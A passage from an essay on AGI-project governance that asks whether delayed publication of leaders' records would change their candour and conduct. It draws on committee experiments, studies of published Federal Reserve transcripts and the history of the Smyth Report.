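Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested whether observation makes people conceal what they don't know. The figures here come from the 2016 manuscript, not the 2018 journal version. The 132 participants, all students in Zurich, worked in groups of two committee members and one observer. A computer chose a red or a blue jar with equal probability, and the committee had to say which.

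Each member received a coloured ball as a clue to the jar's colour. On average, one member in four was well informed and got a ball that always matched the jar. The others got a ball that matched it 55% of the time. Members knew which kind they were, but their partner and the observer did not. The two members told each other their colours, chatted for 90 seconds and voted, and the committee chose red only if both voted for it. The observer then learned the true colour and estimated how likely each member was to be well informed. That estimate alone determined the member's pay, so members earned nothing for a correct decision.

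| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| The decision and each vote | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 16% | 51% | 33% |

Members pooled what they knew when their discussion was secret. Nine in ten told their partner whether they were well or poorly informed, nearly always truthfully, and every poorly informed member gave way to a partner who claimed to be well informed and had seen the other colour. When the observer could read the discussion, only half told their partner how well informed they were. Most of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of those claims were lies. Poorly informed members then gave way less than half the time to a partner who made this claim and had seen the other colour. They had reason to hold out, because a well-informed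 member would never need to change his mind and anyone who did revealed that he was poorly informed.

The rise in total errors from 27% to 33% could be due to chance, but the change in the kind of error is much larger and statistically clear. Red needed both votes, so stubborn members often blocked it, which caused errors when the jar was red but prevented them when it was blue. On these figures, full observation gives better results than secrecy if wrongly choosing red is more than about twice as bad as wrongly choosing blue.

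For an AGI project, the effect of openness would therefore depend on what happens when the board disagrees. If a training run needs unanimous approval, published minutes might lead members to block some safe runs but also more of the dangerous ones, which would be worthwhile if a dangerous run could do irreversible harm. If the run goes ahead unless everyone votes to stop it, the same stubbornness would make it harder to stop. In Visser and Swank's model, where outsiders see only the decision, a unanimity rule instead gives members a reputational reason to approve. Publishing individual votes may weaken that reason, because each member is then judged on their own vote.

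Publishing the votes but keeping the discussion private produced almost as many errors as full observation, although in theory it should have worked as well as secrecy because members could still speak honestly to each other. Of the well-informed members, 19% lied to their partner about the colour of their ball. The observer judged members on their own votes, so a well-informed member lost nothing by misleading his partner and stood out more if the partner got it wrong. This bears on the argument that committees under observation will simply hold a private meeting first, because members who are still competing for the same reputation may not be honest in it.

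Some members were more honest than the theory predicted. Under full observation, 31% of poorly informed members voted against the colour they had first announced, although this showed observers that they were poorly informed. Doing so cost them only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average, and they might have been less willing to do it if their careers had been at stake. The effect of openness also depends on whether members know how able they are. If they do not, as in Visser and Swank's model, Fehrler and Hughes expect openness to do at least as well as secrecy, because once members have said what they saw, their reputation no longer depends on how they vote.

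The observers read the discussion as it happened, so this experiment tests the conformity effect with no lag. It also could not detect any discipline effect, because members could not do better by preparing. Only theory can currently suggest how much of the damage to candour a five-year lag would undo.

### Expecting to justify a decision

People who read the minutes of an AGI project will want to know why its leaders acted as they did and how able they were. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Accountability is most likely to make people think harder and more critically when they do not know the audience's views and expect it to judge how they reached a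 decision rather than how things turned out. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can say it without thinking the decision through.

A delay helps meet the first of these conditions but makes the second harder to meet. The leaders in the opening case can guess what their investors think today, but not what readers will think in five years, so they would do best to have reasons that stand up to any reader. But those readers will know how each decision turned out, and may praise a reckless one that went well or condemn a careful one that went badly. Minutes that record what each member knew and expected at the time would help them judge the reasoning fairly.

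The people an AGI project's leaders answer to now may influence them more than future readers of the project's records. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with staff from several advertising agencies rather than the usual students. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to. An AGI project's leaders answer to investors, a board and perhaps the White House, all of whom can reward or punish them long before the minutes are released.

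### Who controlled the record

Participants in the card, tax and committee experiments had no power over the evidence. They could not delete a message, hold a conversation off the record or vote to abolish the audit. In the card and tax games, the experimenters also fixed the chance of detection and announced it in advance, whereas the leaders of an AGI project can influence that chance. None of these experiments tests how people behave when a project's success would let its leaders cancel the release.

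The stakes were also tiny compared with a career or a company. Participants typically earned between $12 and $60, and sessions lasted up to two hours, not counting the three-week wait in Trento. A more informative experiment would let participants pay to erase part of the record or to talk privately for a minute, and would release the rest months later to people whose opinions the participants value. It could measure how much of the record survives under a short lag and a long one. The deterrence condition depends on this figure, which theorists can only assume.

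## Federal Reserve transcripts: what changed when members knew they would be published

In October 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) learned that there were transcripts of discussions they had thought were off the record. Within weeks, they expected that anything they said would become public about five years later. Unlike the students in the laboratory, they had careers at stake, and the delay was years instead of minutes or weeks. Researchers have since compared how members spoke before and after the discovery, and this comparison is probably the closest existing test of delayed release.

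### How the transcripts came to light

The FOMC has 19 members when every post is filled. Seven are governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), whom the US president nominates, and twelve are presidents of its regional banks. The committee meets eight times a year. Only twelve members vote at any one meeting, but all 19 join the discussion.

From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. Hansen, McMahon and Prat recount in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018) that staff did record over the tapes, but first typed a nearly verbatim transcript and filed a copy. Reuters reported in *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) that the files went back to 1976 and that their discovery drew comparisons with President Nixon's secret White House tapes.

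The Fed was under pressure from Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about its secrecy and about leaks of sensitive information to the markets. The House Banking Committee held two hearings in the autumn of 1993. Most FOMC members found out about the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October, while the Fed was preparing for the second hearing. Four had known since earlier in the year. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, was at first evasive with the congressmen and argued that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The pressure grew, and the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts once they were five years old. It formally extended the rule to new meetings only in February 1995, but Hansen and colleagues think members took this for granted from November 1993.

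Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because it changes one condition, as an experimenter would. The members did not ask for the change and most did not expect it, so it was not a response to how their discussions were going. The old transcripts also let researchers read what members said when they thought nobody outside would ever know. An AGI project that had a release rule from its founding would never allow this comparison of discussions before and after the change. The Fed could publish its old transcripts only because staff had kept them without any duty to publish them, so a retention duty can be valuable even before anyone agrees on a release date.

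### Less open disagreement

Formal votes reveal little about disagreement at the Fed, because members usually vote for the chair's proposal even after arguing against it. Meade (2005) therefore used the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member had agreed with Greenspan's proposal in the discussion. Members stated 1,205 views on the interest rate and disagreed with him in about 15% of them. The share was 19% among members without a vote at that meeting and 12% among those with one.

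Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to dissent once they expected publication. They built a career-concerns model of public and private deliberation and tested it on the Greenspan committee's meetings from 1989 to 1997. In an earlier version of the paper (Meade and Stasavage, 2004), they reported the same result for opinions on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's leaning about future policy.

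*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates the size of the fall in disagreement, using 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. A member counted as disagreeing if their preferred interest rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before the change, governors disagreed 29% of the time. Afterwards, allowing for the state of the economy, the governors' disagreement rate fell by about ten percentage points and the regional presidents' by two to four.

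Disagreement may have fallen for reasons other than members hiding their views. For much of the 1990s the US economy grew steadily with low inflation, which may have left members less to argue about. Members who studied the same data more carefully might also have reached the same conclusion more often. Comparing averages before and after 1993 cannot separate these explanations from conformity, even with statistical controls for the economy.

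### More preparation and less debate

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate them by examining what members talked about and which members changed most. They used transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan to identify topics, then compared speech in the four years before November 1993 with the four years after. Their main results cover only the 19 members serving when the news broke, so that later arrivals don't distort the comparison. This left 920 observations, each covering one member at one meeting.

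Hansen and colleagues analysed two parts of the meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks, and Greenspan said little. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded. The researchers expected publication to improve preparation mainly in the economic discussion (the discipline effect) and to discourage dissent mainly in the policy discussion (the conformity effect).

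To measure content, Hansen and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words into topics by which ones tend to occur together. The researcher chooses the number of topics but does not define them. With 40 topics, most were easy to recognise, such as inflation, trade or commodity prices. The method also estimated how much of each member's speech was about each topic. Hansen and colleagues then identified which topics went with disagreement in Meade's records. They could use the topics in a speech to estimate how likely the speaker was to be going along with Greenspan.

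After 1993, members used about 50% more numbers on average. In the policy discussion, they spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They seem to have replaced some debate with longer, scripted speeches.

Hansen and colleagues do not attribute all of this to publication. From 1993 the Fed lightly edited the transcripts for readability, which may have removed short interjections and made the debate look less lively than it was. The economist John Taylor's influential work on monetary policy, published the same year, may have made central bankers everywhere more technical. The Fed may also have been trying harder to present a united front.

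To get around this, they compared newer members with experienced ones. Career-concerns models predict that people with short records respond most to being observed, because outsiders know least about their ability. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, once remarked that a young president with a family to feed tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors. Anything that affected all members equally, such as a recession, cancels out in the comparison, which takes this form:

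measure of speech = member's own level + meeting's level + a × experience + b × experience (only after November 1993)

Experience is the number of years a member has worked in the Federal Reserve system, and b shows how publication changed the effect of experience. The table compares members whose experience differs by 20 years, roughly the gap between the two largest clusters of members. The last column repeats the comparison using a false date, October 1990, when nothing had happened. Changes are percentages of the earlier average, and an asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

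| What members did | Change after 1993, all members | Extra change for newer members | Extra change for newer members, false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers used, economic discussion | +53%* | +48%* | +48% |
| Words spoken, policy discussion | +30%* | +17% | +54%* |
| Separate statements, policy discussion | −16%* | −34%* | −19% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29%* | −52%* | −24% |
| Numbers used, policy discussion | +45%* | +78%* | −27% |
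| Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | −1% | +4%* | 0% |

In the economic discussion, the share of time newer members spent on data also rose 24% relative to that of experienced colleagues, and their topics moved further from the committee's average. Hansen and colleagues infer that the newer members were preparing more and raising new considerations. In the policy discussion, however, newer members spoke less often, covered fewer topics and were slightly more likely to agree with Greenspan.

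These results are too numerous to be a fluke. Hansen and colleagues made 19 comparisons of this kind across the two discussions, and ten were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one. But some of the results are less reliable than others. At the false date, newer members increased their use of numbers in the economic discussion just as much as they did in 1993. That estimate is too imprecise to be significant, and Hansen and colleagues regard it as noise, but it weakens one of the main signs of better preparation. The time spent on data is stronger evidence, because it moved in the opposite direction at the false date.

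The evidence that members conformed more is stronger for how they spoke than for what they concluded. A 4% rise in the estimated chance of agreement is small, and it lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics instead of 40. When they used Meade and Stasavage's classification of dissent, newer members again seemed to dissent less than experienced ones, but not significantly so. The estimated chance of agreement did not rise for the committee as a whole. The method cannot show whether everyone became more guarded, because it removes any change that newer and experienced members shared.

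Quoting more numbers is also an imperfect sign of effort. Iaryczower and colleagues point out that governors and presidents have strong staffs, and doubt that effort is the main issue on this committee. A governor can ask an assistant for more statistics without thinking harder about them. The problem would be worse at an AGI project, because a model could fill a leader's prepared statement with data in seconds. Readers of the project's minutes would learn more from whether leaders could answer questions about the evidence, but publication seems to have reduced questioning at the Fed.

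### Whether the decisions improved

If newer members prepared better but spoke less freely, the committee could have ended up either better or worse informed. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence, with a method like the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member counts as influential if colleagues later take up the topics he or she raised, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves. After 1993, newer members gained influence relative to experienced ones. Within a meeting, the gain was 2% to 7%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Newer members' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12%.

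Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, since members would be unlikely to take up topics from colleagues who had nothing to offer. However, newer members' influence between meetings could also reflect conformity. They had moved closer to the committee's usual topics in the policy discussion, and committees often return to the same topics at the next meeting, so a member who merely followed the others could appear to lead them. This explains the gain within meetings less well, because that gain starts from the economic discussion, where newer members had moved away from their colleagues. Members can still be wrong about a topic that others take up, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that US monetary policy improved.

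Iaryczower and colleagues address that question more directly by estimating how often members recommended the right policy. In their model, the economy needs either higher or lower interest rates. Some members know which, while the rest have imperfect information and want outsiders to take them for experts. Outsiders see each member's recommendation if the discussion is public, but only the decision if it is secret. The researchers cannot observe which policy was right, so they infer it from the pattern of recommendations and the model's assumptions.

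Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publication led to more correct recommendations in recessions and fewer in booms. Recessions carried more weight in their data, so the overall effect was positive. Their model leaves out effort, so their explanation differs from that of Hansen and colleagues. Regional presidents tended to favour higher interest rates than governors did, and the gap narrowed after 1993. Iaryczower and colleagues think that members suppressed their known leanings to look able and impartial, and that the benefit of this outweighed the harm from pressure to conform.

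Like FOMC members, the heads of safety and research at an AGI project have known leanings. If published minutes led each to argue less predictably for their own side, the board might judge the evidence better, but it might also stop hearing objections from the one person whose job was to raise them. When one FOMC member softens his position, others with overlapping expertise can still argue for it. A small project with a single safety team may have no one else to do so.

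Not every member became more neutral. Regional bank presidents tended to favour lower interest rates when unemployment in their region was high compared with the national rate, and this tendency became clear only after 1993. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that a typical president disagreed with the chair about 29% of the time when regional unemployment was three points below the national average, and almost never when it was a little over three points above. Presidents answer to a board in their own region as well as to a national audience. Publication may therefore lead people to represent the interests of the readers who matter most to them, which at an AGI project might be investors or the government.

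The two studies also differ on whether presidents or governors cared more about their careers and reputations. Hansen and colleagues obtained stronger results after leaving out the governors, and suggest that presidents respond more to career concerns. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor values reputation more, and found that disagreement fell more among governors. One study compares members by experience and the other by office, over different periods, which may explain part of the difference. Both found that publication changed how members behaved, but they differ on how it changed the quality of the advice.

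The quality of members' advice matters less if one person decides. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) finds that the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have a weak effect. Greenspan's committee worked much like a group of advisers. If an AGI project's chief executive dominates its board in the same way, a release rule that mainly affects the other members may change the board's minutes more than its decisions.

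### Five years, and no other lag

Members changed their behaviour even though publication was about five years away, so people do not simply ignore readers that far in the future. This is useful for the deterrence condition, under which delayed release would have no effect if they did. But every meeting since 1993 has had roughly the same lag, so nobody can tell from the transcripts whether a one-year lag would have silenced members further, or whether a 20-year lag would have left them as candid as before.

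The five-year delay may also have been short relative to these members' careers. A full term as governor lasts 14 years, and regional presidents serve renewable five-year terms, so many members could expect to be in office, or looking for their next post, when the transcripts appeared. In an AGI project, the same delay might have less effect on a founder who is already rich than on an engineer at the start of her career.

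Before 1993, members believed that no verbatim record of their meetings would survive. Afterwards they knew that one existed and expected its release. Some of the change in how they spoke may therefore come from knowing they were recorded, and a project that kept its transcripts sealed forever might lose some of the same candour without gaining any accountability. Members had also just watched Congress force the Fed to open files that they thought staff had destroyed. This gave them some reason to doubt that the five-year lag would hold, and they may have spoken as if the transcripts could be released sooner.

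None of these studies tests whether delayed release prevents misconduct. Setting interest rates mostly requires judgement, and members are seldom tempted to do anything they would need to hide. Leaking, which had angered Gonzalez, may be an exception, but neither Hansen and colleagues nor Meade and Stasavage set out to measure whether leaks became rarer. Transcripts would probably not have captured leaks anyway, since officials leak outside the meetings. Similarly, an AGI project's minutes could show that a board approved a shortened safety test, but not that a director told an investor about it that evening.

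Disagreement at the Fed also changes for reasons unrelated to the transcripts. Lacker (2024) complains that in recent years dissenting votes became scarce and members' public statements more alike, which he takes as strong evidence that the range of views narrowed. The transcript rule did not change during this period. Leadership, recruitment and the difficulty of the economic problem can also affect disagreement, so a simple comparison of dissent before and after 1993 may credit publication with changes that had other causes.

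### Where the discussion may have gone

Members may have moved their arguments out of the recorded meeting. If so, the transcripts would exaggerate the loss of candour and omit part of how the committee reached its decisions. Hansen and colleagues consider a secret meeting of the full committee unlikely. A 1976 law, the Government in the Sunshine Act, restricts such meetings at federal bodies, and the FOMC follows similar rules, though its meetings are closed to the public. The debate did not move to conference calls either. The committee held 27 calls in the four years before November 1993 and eight in the four years after, and the number that dealt with monetary policy fell from 16 to five.

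Private one-on-one conversations are harder to rule out. Laurence Meyer, a governor under Greenspan, later said that the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain his view of the economy and indicate which way he was leaning. Greenspan did not do the same with the regional presidents. Hansen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the governors, and the main results became stronger. The results should have weakened if such visits had been the main cause of the change.

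This test covers one kind of private conversation. It does not show how much members discussed by telephone or whether regional presidents consulted each other, and it provides little evidence about recent practice. Jerome Powell, chair until 2026, was known for extensively canvassing colleagues before meetings, according to Reuters, and no transcript covers those conversations. A chair may do this simply to run a meeting well, but the transcript still begins after some members have heard the chair's case and told him theirs.

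An AGI project could move its discussions out of formal meetings more easily than the Fed could. The Fed's regional presidents work in twelve cities and see each other mainly at meetings, whereas a project's leaders may share a building and talk all day. A release rule that covered only formal board meetings would miss much of what those leaders said.

### The dispute over the tape recorder

One response is to record only the part of the meeting where publication does the most good. Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, reviewed the Bank of England's practice in 2014. Its Monetary Policy Committee met over two days. Members debated freely on the first day and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. Warsh says his review led the Bank to stop recording the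 first round of discussion.

Hansen and colleagues approve of this arrangement because it follows the pattern they found at the Fed. Members do their thinking before the second day, so publishing that day's discussion should reduce candour only slightly and should encourage them to prepare better arguments. Publishing the first day's discussion might stifle debate. The same division could suit an AGI project, whose leaders could argue freely about whether to trust a model and then explain their votes on the record.

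An explanation given after the argument may leave out views that did not prevail. Iaryczower and colleagues found that at the FOMC between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations voiced in discussion differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. If a project leader objects to shortening a safety test but gives way before the recorder starts, later readers may never learn that anyone objected. They would have a better-argued account of the decision but be less likely to notice what was wrong with it. A rule letting any member put an objection on the record, even after voting with the majority, could reduce this loss.

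Warsh wants the Fed to make the same change. In a 2023 interview, which Reuters reported shortly before he became chair in May 2026, he proposed taping only a final round in which members explain their votes. He said members do not want to be proved wrong in hindsight, so they "instinctively tend to hedge their bets" when they are taped. He would prefer a "family fight" in which someone who thinks the case is 60–40 argues as if it were 95–5, so that the committee hears the best version of each side. People are unlikely to argue this way if they expect readers to mistake the argument for their considered opinion.

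Warsh's account fits the fall in questions and separate statements after 1993. But he joined the committee long after publication began, so he never served on it when members thought nobody would read their words. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, worked at the Fed through the change and, as a staff member, took part in the first discussions about what to do with the transcripts. He told Reuters that publication impeded discussion "to some extent", and that members came to rely more on prepared statements and were better prepared as a result. This is one official's recollection, but it matches what Hansen and colleagues found by analysing the text. Kohn added that meetings also lose spontaneity when chairs hear members out beforehand, which recording less would not change.

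Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed and politics, told Reuters that people will become suspicious once they learn the Fed is turning off the recorder, and will ask how it reached its decisions. President Trump was seeking more influence over the Fed at the time, which would make such suspicions more likely. If the Fed had never published transcripts, their absence might have aroused no suspicion, but after thirty years readers expect them and will wonder why they have stopped. An AGI project that narrowed its release rule would face the same problem, especially if it did so just before a controversial decision. The risk of arousing suspicion gives a well-established rule some protection, but it also gives cautious leaders a reason not to adopt one.

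Warsh's proposal is less drastic than cancelling releases that are already due. He wants to change what the Fed tapes in future, which would not help a member who regrets a remark from 2024. The deterrence condition allows for a repeal that removes the penalty for past conduct, but a repeal that affects only future records would leave that penalty intact. The founders of an AGI project could make this distinction explicit by letting later leaders change the rule for new records but not old ones.

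At his first press conference as chair, on 17 June 2026, Warsh announced a task force on the Fed's communications, one of five he hoped would mostly finish by the end of the year. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), he included transcripts and minutes in the communications review and said he did not want to prejudge the outcome. He also said the committee had just had "a good family fight", which suggests that members can still argue in a taped meeting. Under the current rule, the Fed will publish the meeting's transcript in about five years, and readers will then be able to check his description.

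As far as his prepared remarks show, the task force's view on transcripts was still not public when Warsh opened his press conference on 28 October. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), he announced that the committee will devote one of its eight meetings in 2027 to long-term strategy, with no vote on interest rates expected, and that he expects two such meetings in 2028. He did not say whether the Fed would publish transcripts of them. If the Fed later adopted his proposal to tape only the round in which members explain their votes, a strategy meeting without a vote might leave no transcript. If the leaders of an AGI project copied that rule, then agreed at one meeting to let a model do their research but voted on it later, the project could lose the record of the first meeting.

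## The Manhattan Project: the Smyth Report and the records kept back

The leaders of the Manhattan Project controlled what the public would read in the Smyth Report. They chose its author, set rules for what he could include and checked his drafts. The report appeared on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Some of the project's other records stayed secret for decades, including those of doctors who had injected hospital patients with plutonium.

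The Manhattan Project resembles a future AGI project more closely than the Fed does, because its success changed the balance of power before outsiders could respond.

### How the report was written

Henry DeWolf Smyth chaired Princeton's physics department and worked at the project's Chicago laboratory. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he recalled discussing a public report in the autumn of 1943 with Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, and James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators. According to the University of Utah, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, commissioned the report in April 1944, to be released after the expected use of the bomb.

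Conant and Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, wanted an informed public. In September 1944 they told the Secretary of War that the government would need to publish a fairly detailed history once it had used the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* quotes their letter, in which they asked for the essential scientific facts and for credit to individual scientists. Smyth likewise wrote in his preface, reproduced on the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report* page, that citizens were responsible for the nation's policy and needed information to carry out that responsibility. He wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to everyone else.

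To limit what people said, Groves stated in his foreword that the book contained all the scientific information the government could safely release, and he threatened anyone who disclosed more with severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes the book as a kind of declassification guide for the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the project. They could talk about anything in it and had to treat everything else as secret. Groves had learned at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, that local reporters dug up a good deal by themselves when he told them nothing, but that a limited story tended to satisfy them.

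*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains that Groves wanted the report to include more names because he feared that scientists and contractors who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit. Smyth found it curious that both the people who wanted to release the most information and those who wanted to release the least had supported his report.

Smyth wrote the report in a Princeton office with bars on the windows and an armed guard next door. Groves and Conant criticised the drafts, and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, checked the last one paragraph by paragraph. Couriers then took copies to selected project leaders, some of whom had only a few hours to read them. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed by the report until Groves and Conant persuaded him that some disclosure would help protect the essential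 secrets.

The army printed a thousand copies of the Smyth Report at the Pentagon and locked them in Groves's office. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, President Truman heard the arguments for and against releasing it. Bush recalled in his memoirs, which Wellerstein cites, that Truman stared at the ceiling, said he regretted having to make such decisions, and ordered publication.

### What the rules let through

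The earliest written rules for the report date from 21 May 1945. To be included, a piece of information had to matter to readers, either because it was important to a reasonable understanding of the whole project or because it would interest and help American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists already knew it.
- They could work it out from existing knowledge and the news that the project had succeeded.
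- It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs.
- A group of up to 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

As late as 31 July, someone tightened the second condition so that it covered only what scientists "will surely" deduce.

These conditions are a way to estimate how much work publication would save a rival, and an AGI project could sort its technical records similarly. But the fifteen-scientist test would be hard to apply because AI models may greatly increase what a small group can discover in a year.

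The rules did not require Smyth to report mistakes or disagreements. His draft chapter on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, included a critical comment on the choice of site. In April 1945 he told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, that the comment would be deleted. He had included similar comments in other chapters because he thought the original draft should record that such opinions existed, though he expected those comments to be deleted too. Wellerstein does not know what the criticism was. Unless it revealed something technical, removing it can't have done much to keep the bomb secret.

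Most of the other cuts had a clearer security purpose. Groves and Conant removed material on bomb design, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry, but kept the nuclear physics, which scientists elsewhere largely knew. Smyth could explain the principle of separating uranium isotopes by passing a gas through porous barriers, but could not reveal how to make the barriers or that a layer of nickel stopped the gas from corroding the plant. The report gave two paragraphs to Hanford, which used a fifth of the project's resources.

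The Smyth Report exaggerated the role of physicists. In August 1944 the physics divisions at Los Alamos had about 20% of the laboratory's staff, compared with 22% in chemistry and 28% in engineering and ordnance. Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose 2008 dissertation Wellerstein draws on, found that later histories of the bomb inherited this bias. She attributes it to the security rules and to Smyth's own idea of what counted as interesting science. Wellerstein thinks her readers have underestimated the second cause, since physicists had started the project and ran much of it. He rejects the historian Jimena Canales's newer theory that officials played down chemistry so that the public would not associate the bomb with poison gas. None of the documents he has seen connects that worry to the report, and officials began to worry about reports of radiation sickness only after the text was final. Historians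 can test a theory like this only because the rules, letters and early drafts survive along with the published book.

Elyse Graham and Frank von Hippel disagree about whether the report misled its readers. Graham, in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, complains that it omits most of the people whose skills made the bomb possible, from metallurgists to the women who did calculations for its mathematical models. Von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, replies that it included what security allowed. Smyth warned readers in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that secrecy had affected the details and the emphasis, and he repeated the warning at the start of his chapter on the bomb. But as Wellerstein points out, he seldom indicated what was missing at a particular point, so an untrained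 reader could take a partial account of a process for a full one. An AGI project could avoid this by marking each cut where it occurs.

### Whether it helped the Soviet Union

Soviet officials thought the report was useful. They had typeset a Russian translation by mid-November 1945 and printed about 30,000 copies the following January. Scientists and engineers on the Soviet bomb project consulted it when they ran into difficulties. A published book could go to every engineer who needed it, unlike documents stolen by spies. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, considered its details invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because they showed which lines of research could succeed.

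The Russian translators read the Smyth Report closely, as their handling of one sentence shows. The sentence referred to poisoning, an effect in which some fission products absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor running, and which nearly stopped the Hanford plant from working. Groves thought the reference was a borderline case, but it went into the first printing and was then deleted from the Princeton University Press edition. *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»*, by voiks, reproduces a post by Wellerstein showing that the Russian version relied mainly on the Princeton edition but included the deleted sentence word for word. A translator had evidently compared the two texts, and the deletion may have drawn attention to what it was meant to hide. An AGI project that published too much about a dangerous method could face the same problem if it tried to withdraw the information.

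In 1947, Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission that took over the project, called the report a serious breach of security. Dwight Eisenhower complained in 1952 that it had given away too much, including the locations of the production plants.

Smyth answered such critics in his 1962 article. He argued that scientists around the world knew the basic principles before the project began, and that Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that a bomb could be made. Any large industrial country could then build one with time and an enormous engineering effort. The Soviet Union also had spies inside the project. He added that the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb very quickly even though the US government had published nothing official about that weapon.

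The argument about spies is the strongest of these. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb two months before the report came out, including design details that Smyth had to omit. The hydrogen bomb is weaker evidence, because by then Soviet scientists had already built an atomic bomb and no longer needed a general guide. Smyth was also defending his own work, and he remembered it a little too favorably. He listed the cause of the Hanford poisoning among the secrets the report had kept, although the first printing alluded to the problem.

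The Smyth Report probably saved Soviet engineers some time by confirming which methods had worked, but nobody has separated its contribution from that of the spies, and Smyth thought nobody could. By 1962 he did not think it mattered much whether secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two. A delay of that length could matter much more to an AGI project, because its whole lead over its rivals might be shorter.

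In return, Americans got information they could use to decide what to do next. Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) quotes Smyth's closing statement that the people should debate the bomb's future and decide through their representatives. Congress soon debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and chose a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Smyth found it hard to see how that debate could have happened with less information. His claim is plausible, although the bombings alone would have forced some debate.

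### Whether it could have disciplined anyone

The project's leaders knew about the report early. The governing committee approved the plan for it in May 1944, and a letter asked senior managers, including Oppenheimer, to give Smyth access to the documents he needed. The leaders therefore had more than a year in which the expectation of being written about could have changed what they did. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, gives a peak workforce of roughly 130,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the report.

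The project's leaders had little reason to fear the Smyth Report. Smyth recalled that while he was writing it, nobody was certain it would be published. If it was, the leaders would have read it first, and Groves could remove passages he disliked. Under the deterrence condition, even a release within days of the event would have deterred very little, because the chance that the report would expose something embarrassing was close to zero. Groves also commissioned it after some of the largest decisions had been made, including those to build the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Hanford.

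The Smyth Report, released after both bombs had fallen, describes how the project made a bomb but says much less about how officials decided to use one. In June 1945, a group of scientists at the Chicago laboratory wrote what became known as the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Smyth mentioned in his closing pages that scientists had vigorously debated the political questions, but he did not say who had argued for what.

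Groves's threat of prosecution put pressure on the staff, who now knew exactly which subjects they must not discuss. A similar document from an AGI project might look to outsiders like openness but mainly silence employees. Preparing the report had the more useful side effect of making managers collect documents and explain their decisions to someone who wrote them down.

*Secrecy Unveiled* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) reports that Wellerstein knows of no other case in which a book about a secret weapon was published right after the weapon's first use. The precedent for an AGI project is prompt but selective disclosure after the decisive act. Groves (1963) told an interviewer that the main purpose of the secrecy had been military surprise. That purpose ended at Hiroshima, and publication followed within a week. In effect, the project controlled the event that triggered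 disclosure. The leaders of an AGI project could follow this precedent faithfully by letting a model automate their research in secret, then publishing an accurate and interesting account of how they had trained it.

### The records behind the report

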